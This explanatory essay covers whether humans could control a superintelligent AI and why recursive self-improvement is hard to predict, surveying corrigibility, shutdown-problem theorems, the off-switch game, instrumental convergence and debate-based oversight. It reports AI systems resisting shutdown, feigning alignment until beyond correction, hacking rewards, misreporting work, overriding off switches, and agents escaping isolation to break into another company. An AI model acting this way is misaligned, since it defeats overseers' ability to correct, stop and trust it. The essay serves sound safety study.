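# Whether humans could control a superintelligent AI, and why AI that develops itself is hard to predict

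## What superintelligence, control and an intelligence explosion mean

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, and it is unclear whether people could keep control of one. A related question is whether AI that does AI research without human help could set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Both questions go back to the British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

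### Turing and Good

In a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, Turing argued that people should expect thinking machines "to take control" at some stage, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants had destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would supplant them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark Turing made that year. He said people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

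Good's report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) already outlines how machines might get so far ahead. Good wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. Whether this led to Utopia or to extermination would, he thought, depend on how the machines handled the problem, and the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

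The version that people still quote comes from Good's later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argues that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

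Good's condition requires the machine itself to tell people how to control it, so they would need its cooperation before they had any means of securing it. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the argument usually leave out this condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. He wrote this in a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant. Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, in a line that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but this did not happen.

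### Three forms of superintelligence

Most writers now call Good's ultraintelligent machine a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) established much of the vocabulary, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes.

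A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Its advantage over people would be something like people's advantage over chimpanzees, which could not follow an algebra proof however long they had or however many of them worked together.

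Each form is hard for a human to supervise for a different reason. A supervisor has no time to react to a system that is much faster, and cannot check all the work of a very large number of systems. Higher-quality intelligence is harder still to supervise, because the supervisor may study the work for as long as they like and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. AI could also reach the collective form without any gain in quality, because developers can copy a trained model and run the copies side by side. A system no better than a good human expert could in this way become a very large organisation of experts.

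Experts disagree about how far off superintelligence is. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, the MIT professor Max Tegmark said that people were getting close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. The word "general" is important here. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of more than twenty researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyber operations long before it became superhuman in general.

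### Control, alignment and oversight

Control is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct and stop an AI system, whatever the system would do on its own. Alignment is the match between what the system aims at and what its developers or users intend. A system can have one without the other, though they are easy to confuse because nobody has a reason to stop a well-aligned system. An AI that manages a country's power grid exactly as the operators wish, but that nobody can switch off or overrule, is aligned but not under control. If an AI with very bad aims runs on a sealed computer with a working off switch, people control it for as long as the seal and the switch hold.

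Oversight means checking a system's work and conduct well enough to notice and correct faults. Control depends on oversight because an off switch is of little use if people can't tell when to use it.

Bostrom divides methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do. Developers might confine it to isolated computers, deny it a network connection, or install tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes the system's aims so that it has no inclination to do harm. Turing's power switch is a form of capability control, and Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings is a form of motivation selection.

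Each approach has a weakness. Limits on capability have to withstand whatever the system can do to get around them, and they have already failed with AI far short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation from one another on a test of hacking skill, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Shaping a system's aims would avoid this problem, but only if developers can tell which aims they have produced, which is hard because of how they make AI models.

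### How developers train, test and run a model

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, the network predicts the next fragment of passages of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In later stages, developers train the network on demonstrations by experts, on ratings of its answers, and on problems that a computer can mark, such as sums or coding tasks. The model makes its own attempts at these problems, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Chan and colleagues credit this last method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and they estimate that the longest training runs take three months or more. Developers then test the model by measuring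 its skills on standard sets of problems and trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. To run it, they load copies of the finished weights onto many computers. They may also connect each copy to tools such as a code editor or a web browser, which makes it an "agent" that can carry out long tasks. Training, testing and running all use compute, meaning computing hardware and its use. Developers shape the model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others, not by writing it line by line, so they have to infer from tests what sort of system they have.

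### Degrees of working without human help

AI research means finding better ways to do all this. Researchers propose changes to the training method or the data, test them on a small scale, and keep what helps. One measure of their progress is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that, by a simple version of this measure, better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

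AI can take part in this work to different degrees. It can assist, writing code or analysing output while a person decides what to try. It can lead under supervision, planning and carrying out research while a person sets the goal and reviews the result. Or it can do everything, from choosing the question to training the successor, with no person involved.

Chan and colleagues report figures published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that bear on the first two degrees. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They completed about 1% of research and development with only high-level human supervision early in 2026 and 26% in August. These figures are self-reported and measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that a laboratory can hand over most of its coding well before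 it hands over its research. People still have to step in because the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish being able to fully automate research from actually doing so, because regulation or slowness to change might lead companies to keep employing people even if AI could match human researchers at equal cost. The phrase "without human help" refers only to the research. People would still make the chips, generate the electricity and pay for both.

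### Four things that often run together

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use the phrase inconsistently. Some reserve it for full automation, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode, speed progress up somewhat, or fizzle out. Full automation of AI research means that AI replaces all human work in that research. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration fast enough to fit years of progress into months or less.

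Recursive self-improvement can happen without full automation. For example, an imaginary laboratory has a fixed number of computers, and its human researchers need a year to double algorithmic efficiency. Its model starts writing code for the next model, which then writes better code, but people still choose every experiment.

Now the AI takes over all of the research, and the next doubling takes six months. But the easy ideas have already been found, so the doubling after that takes seven months, and the following one eight. Fully automating the laboratory's research sped it up at first, but progress is now slowing down, so there is no self-sustaining acceleration.

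Suppose instead that the growing ability of the AI researchers slightly outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that each doubling takes 1% less time than the last. Progress now accelerates on its own, but too gradually to call an explosion. When the methods reach their limits after ten doublings and nearly five years, the last doubling has still taken about five and a half months. If each doubling took a quarter less time than the one before, in under two years the laboratory would be doubling efficiency in about eighteen days, twenty times as fast as its former human staff did.

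The example simplifies the sequence. Self-sustaining acceleration does not strictly require full automation, for instance, since a fixed number of people could remain at work as long as progress did not depend on hiring more. But the example does show the gap in Good's argument. He showed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but did not address how much harder each further improvement would be to find. Cunningham and colleagues object to his word "unquestionably" on these grounds, arguing that the explosion may not follow if returns diminish or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

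Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The last version of the laboratory would qualify on paper, because if every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Ord doubts whether anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. The infinity is a feature of the equations, and something would stop the process first. The looser meaning is more useful for questions about control, since people could lose control long before capabilities approached infinity. However, Chan and colleagues concede that it is tricky to define precisely, and there is no agreed test for when such an explosion has begun.

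### Why the two questions belong together

Controlling an AI system takes time, because people have to test it, notice what is wrong, find a remedy and check that it works before the next system arrives. It also takes understanding, which engineers mostly acquire by building the system themselves. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for this work. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond. Automating AI research would erode engineers' understanding even if progress stayed at its present pace. Chan and colleagues argue that as people drop out of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. Good anticipated this loss of understanding in 1965, when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would make all later machines,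 "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also speed up safety research, which would make the loss of time matter less. But people would then be relying on AI systems for the means of controlling AI systems, which is the condition Good described.

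## Why a superintelligent system might resist correction

Good's condition for safety was that the machine be docile. Many AI researchers doubt that it would be docile by default. They argue that a very capable system could have reasons to resist correction even if nobody gave it a desire to survive or gain power. Critics have disputed most steps of this argument.

### What training selects

Developers train a model by rewarding its outputs, so nobody writes down a goal for it to follow. The model may still end up with a goal, in the sense that its choices reliably tend towards some result. But two models with different goals can behave identically throughout training, in which case training cannot favour the one the developers wanted.

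Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, describes a case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In other cases the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn it. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue keys for their own sake. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

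A superintelligent system would presumably work out what its developers had meant, but *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why it might still resist correction. Suppose a system has goal A and discovers that its developers intended goal B. It still judges its options by goal A, so it would count having A replaced with B as a bad outcome. It might do best by acting as though it had goal B until the developers could no longer correct it. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence of the system's goals, which is one reason why a stronger system's work is so difficult to check.

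Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but thinks the argument requires much more than that. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He also points out that many known failures involve very simple systems, whereas language models have learned from text on nearly everything people know. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give all living humans tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

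This is decent evidence that such models understand what people want, but weaker evidence about what they would do, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a task. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

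Nobody knows what goals a superintelligent system would have, but this may matter less than one would expect, because very different goals require some of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system has a reason to stay in operation whatever its goal is, since it usually can't achieve the goal after someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system would have this reason even without a survival instinct, as long as it could predict that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal.

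Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means usually proposed are staying in operation, acquiring resources, keeping one's present goals and improving oneself.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this thesis. In a simple example, a robot can go left and shut down for good, or go right and settle permanently in room A, B or C. Its goal is a list of scores, one for each of these four final states.

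Suppose shutdown and rooms A, B and C all have different scores, but nobody knows which has which. There are 24 ways to assign the scores. In 6 of them, shutdown has the highest score, and a robot that cares about the long run should go left. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest score, and the robot should go right. The proof takes each goal in which shutdown has the top score and swaps that score with room A's, which produces a goal for which going right is best. The same works for rooms B and C. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would have the top score in only one goal in 1,001.

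Turner and colleagues define power in a similar way, as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 0.5. An agent that can choose the best of three states can expect 0.75. Keeping options open is therefore a way of seeking power. They apply their theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. For most ways of scoring the final states, the player should avoid dying, even though most of those scorings are very different from the real game's.

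They acknowledge the result's limits. It covers agents that choose perfectly, which even superhuman systems rarely do, though a chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. The word "most" also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the scores, but developers do not choose goals at random. A developer who wants the robot to accept shutdown will try to train it to score shutdown highly when someone asks for it. The theorem shows that a carelessly chosen goal would probably be bad, but it does not show how often a carefully chosen goal would be.

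### How much the convergence argument proves

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also looks at randomly chosen goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that rationality makes an agent more likely to make certain choices, including ones that leave less to chance and ones that preserve its present desires. The tendency to preserve desires supports Bostrom, but a shift in the odds is weaker than his conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think Gallow's work casts doubt on some of the traditional arguments, and say that the exact strength of instrumental convergence is still under investigation.

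*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal can still take the means to every goal it has, because by the time it stops serving the old goal, it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about a system that plans by scoring possible futures against its current goal. Such a system would give a low score to futures in which its successor pursues something else.

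Thorstad has made the most sustained attack. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. His 2026 paper separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

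Thorstad objects that people use arguments for the first claim as if they supported the third. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power somewhat useful but care too much about the consequences to take it by force. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about countries, which often seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor.

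In the bank example, though, Thorstad's other values hold him back, and the dispute is about whether developers can reliably give an AI such values. The example with countries is not very reassuring either, because most countries could not wipe out their competitors if they tried. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that convergence results are more likely to predict agents' behavior when the agents can expect a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A system of modest ability gains little by defying people who can easily stop it, but a superintelligence might have a real chance of success. The objection is therefore strongest for less capable systems, which people have least reason to worry about.

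The convergence argument is therefore a reason to expect some pressure towards resisting shutdown, though how strong it would be is unknown. Researchers have seen some current models resist shutdown in tests. Whether that pressure would be dangerous depends on the system's other goals, so a natural response is to try to build a system that has no incentive to resist correction.

### Corrigibility

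Soares and colleagues describe a "corrigible" system as one that tolerates or helps with its developers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the fault. It also preserves the developers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so anything it builds has to be corrigible too.

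Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no incentive to deceive its developers or interfere with its off switch than penalise it for doing so. They think a penalised system would still have an incentive to mislead its developers, and would look for ways to do it that fell outside the definition of deception. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

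"Corrigibility" examines how hard it is to build a system that accepts correction, using the example of a system with a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, should build only systems that also obey the button, and should otherwise do its work. Suppose the system expects to earn 100 points by working. If its developers award it 10 points for shutting down on request, it will give up some points to stop them from pressing the button. If they award it 1,000 points, it will score more by shutting down, and may do something harmful to make them press the button.

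Some philosophers think this second kind of system would be worth having. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, proposes giving AI the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Goldstein argues that the risk of manipulation is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest. The proposal depends on the system being able to reach its own off switch, because otherwise threatening people may be the quickest way to get them to press it.

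The obvious compromise is to make shutdown worth exactly 100 points, so that the system is indifferent. Since its prospects change as it works, the number of points has to change with them. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a rule under which, if someone presses the button, the system receives the points it would have expected had nobody pressed it, minus whatever it expects to gain from the shutdown itself. It then expects the same total either way, and they prove that it won't give up even a tiny fraction of a point to change the chance that someone presses the button.

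This rule has two faults. Suppose the system writes software to control heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop function saves one minute. If someone later presses the button, the machinery will keep running, which is a terrible result by the standard of safe shutdown. But the rule automatically compensates the system for that result and also credits it with the value of the saved minute, so the system leaves the stop function out. It would do this for any saving, however small, and regardless of the harm to the shutdown procedure, because the rule compensates it for everything that happens after someone presses the button.

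The other fault is in how the rule calculates the points it gives the system when the button is pressed. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score given an unpressed button is 10. The rule gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so building the arm looks twice as good as watching. Soares and colleagues compare this to managing the news. A system without access to its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down in those cases.

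Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They consider the machinery problem harder, because the method depends on compensating the system for shutdown. They also note that "shut down" is hard to define for a system that has started, for example, constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once may endanger people nearby, while taking the building down first would require the system to keep running for days.

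### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley presents three theorems about why the problem is difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the first, which assumes an agent that plans by working backwards from the end and has fairly ordinary preferences. For example, if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z, and it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the shutdown button is left unpressed to what it expects when the button is pressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the button to be pressed. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents like this will often interfere with the button even when doing so requires a sacrifice.

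The theorem takes the agent's preferences as given. An agent that cared enough about obedience would prefer accepting shutdown to blocking the button, so the theorem would predict that it doesn't block the button. The theorem therefore shows that shutdown is a problem for agents that prefer to stay on, but not how common or how determined such agents would be.

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone may be unable to say whether they would prefer a career in law or in music, and still be unable to say after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them choose law. A gap in preferences can therefore survive small changes that would end the exact indifference Soares and colleagues tried to create.

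Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. For example, a robot might make two cups of coffee if someone shuts it down early and five if nobody does. It can block the shutdown button, but the effort reduces its output by one cup. An ordinary coffee-making robot would block the button to make four cups instead of two. Thornley's robot has no preference between a short run with two cups and a long run with four. But it prefers two cups to one in a short run and five to four in a long run, so it does better by leaving the button alone, however long it runs.

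By the same reasoning, if blocking the button isn't worth a cup of coffee to the robot, repairing a broken button isn't either. The robot has no reason to interfere with its off switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build off switches into the machines it makes. This is a weakness, because a corrigible system should do both, and developers would have to train for that separately. They would also have to produce the gap in preferences by rewarding behaviour, and then use tests to work out whether the system has the gap or has only learned to behave as if it did.

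*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes another approach, which gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of success at a task can outweigh even a small failure to obey. This would stop a system from giving up its off switch to get a better result. But Soares and colleagues had already warned against making a system preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

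### The off-switch game

The approaches described so far try to make the system neutral about shutdown or obedient when told to shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead try to give it a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the off switch.

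Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 on average. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The robot does better by leaving its off switch working because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

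But humans make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 9.5(1 − *e*) − *e*, or 9.5 − 10.5*e*. This falls below 8.5 once *e* passes about 9.5%, and a robot that wants only what is best for the human will then bypass the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

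Next, suppose the robot's judgement improves while the stakes stay at +10 and −20. The table shows how often the human can be wrong before the robot no longer benefits from deferring.

| Robot's estimate that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Human error rate above which the robot does better by acting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A human who is wrong 5% of the time is worth consulting in the first row but not in the others, because the robot makes fewer mistakes in those rows and the human's advice is less useful to it. People who wanted to oversee a superintelligence would have to keep reducing their error rate as fast as the machine reduced its own, on decisions they understood less and less.

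Whether the robot benefits from deferring also depends on the kind of mistakes the human makes. In the original example, if the human never blocked a good action but let every bad one through, the robot would do as well by deferring as by acting alone, at 8.5. If the human caught every bad action but wrongly stopped one good action in nine, deferring would be worse than acting alone. This robot therefore has most to lose from an overcautious supervisor, the kind many people would want in charge of a superintelligence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

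Higher stakes, however, make the robot more willing to defer. If a bad action would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 20, a robot that saw a 0.1% chance of its action being bad would still defer to a human who was wrong up to 9% of the time. This helps only if the robot recognises that the outcome would be a disaster. Developers could also make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

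The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what the human wants from those sources and then decide for itself what to do. The robot may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

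Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises two more problems with the guarantee that the robot will defer. The robot defers because it expects to learn something, and the guarantee resembles a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that a real AI would meet either condition. Developers might want it to give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes prefer to avoid information because it could mislead them. Revising beliefs by the standard rule also generally takes too much computation to be practical, and an AI that sees any chance of revising its beliefs incorrectly can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

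Neth's other problem arises even if the robot values learning, because it might misread the answer. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking her first is worth only slightly more, at 40.5. If the assistant misheard "yes" as "no", or the reverse, in just over 1% of cases, it would do better to book without asking.

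An AI may also avoid shutdown because it and the human have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which each sees only part of the situation, and finds that an AI trying to help a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, the human might see an alarming error message that the AI knows is harmless. Pressing the switch is reasonable given what the human can see, but the AI correctly expects a worse result if they do. Letting the two communicate doesn't always help, because a limited channel can make the AI defer less often than it would with none.

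None of these results requires an AI with bad aims. In the off-switch game, the robot's goals are exactly the human's, yet it still overrides the human once it is confident enough in its own judgement. If its judgement really is better, the human may benefit. But people would then be relying on both the machine's values and its confidence being right, and they would no longer have control if either were wrong.

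### Could advanced AI remain a tool?

All of these arguments assume a system that pursues some goal over time, and sceptics question whether anyone needs to build one. A route planner searches for a good route, returns it and pursues no goal after that. If very advanced AI worked the same way, people could switch it off between jobs like any other software, and the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply.

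Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They mean this as a description of current AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice about how people should treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without a technical breakthrough.

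Researchers disagree about whether current systems have goals. Neth grants that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these theorems. But Cappelen and colleagues cite the view that current language models are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If that view is right, it's too late to keep goals out of AI, though the goals might be short-lived or harmless.

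*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection seems fair, though limited. How quickly businesses adopt a technology has little to do with whether its most advanced version would allow itself to be switched off.

A more practical reply is that people want AI that can act. One premise in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the power-seeking argument, which Thorstad sets out before criticising, is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful systems that pursue goals. Developers already run models as agents, because a system that finishes a job is more valuable than one that only advises on it.

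The coffee argument also applies to short-term goals. A system with a week's work to do has some reason to avoid being switched off that week. It is much less dangerous than a system with plans for the next century, because the reason disappears when the job ends and developers can limit what the system can do in the meantime. But some jobs have no natural end, and a company that told an AI to keep improving its models would be giving it a lasting goal.

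Narayanan and Kapoor's advice may therefore prove sounder than their forecast. People could choose to keep AI's tasks short and its powers narrow, and the arguments for instrumental convergence are good reasons to do so. But they would have to keep giving up some of the technology's potential benefits while competitors did not.

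## How people could supervise an AI more capable than they are

Even if people keep an AI's tasks short and its powers narrow, somebody still has to check its work, and this gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisor. Researchers have proposed methods, called "scalable oversight", that are meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems, usually with the help of other AI.

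### Why human approval is not enough

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rating records whether an answer looked right to the rater, which closely matches whether it was right as long as the rater can spot mistakes. But suppose a model writes two programs, one correct and one with a fault that the rater can't see. If they look equally good, they get the same rating, and training doesn't favour the correct one. If the faulty program looks tidier, it gets a higher rating, so training favours it.

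The same thing happens when an AI does the rating. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems and had a smaller, weaker Google model mark its answers. They used the correct answers to track the trained model's accuracy but not to train it. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its marks kept going up. It had begun learning to satisfy the marker instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened sooner when they weakened the marker further.

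Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor might catch such problems by reading it. But OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than before.

Nobody can test a supervision method on a superintelligence, so researchers instead pair a strong system with a weaker supervisor. They choose questions whose answers they know but the supervisor doesn't, and measure how much the method helps.

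### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, developers need only the opening answers, because an AI that has learned to expect a good opponent should give an answer it can defend.

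The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. One reason to expect this is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs only one part that the judge can see is false. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact, and doesn't have to compare every destination in the world. The debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. If both AIs choose their best points, the judge can assume that the points they left out would have done no better.

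Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A computer can solve problems in the class P quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For problems in NP, it can quickly check evidence that the answer is "yes", although finding that evidence may take far longer. In the analogy, a judge working alone can solve problems in P, and a judge who checks one AI's work can solve problems in NP. With two AIs debating for enough rounds, the same judge could solve any problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

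Each round of debate extends the range of questions the judge can decide. If H is the judge's verdict and q is the question, a single AI looks for evidence x that makes the judge accept H(q, x). In a debate with Bob, Alice needs an x for which the judge accepts H(q, x, y) whatever reply y Bob makes. Her evidence must therefore withstand every possible objection, even though the judge hears only one.

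Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. The judge can add numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her false total, at least one of them is false, and Bob points it out. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. This takes at most twenty splits, and doubling the range would add only one.

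The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed procedure. Irving and colleagues don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with human judges. The prime-counting example also works only if Bob knows which half is wrong.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Bob can't always tell which of Alice's claims is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both AIs can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains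 no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. He will probably challenge a range that contains no factor and lose the debate, even though he is right that the number isn't prime. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and by 2020 it had already appeared in experiments that weren't designed to produce it.

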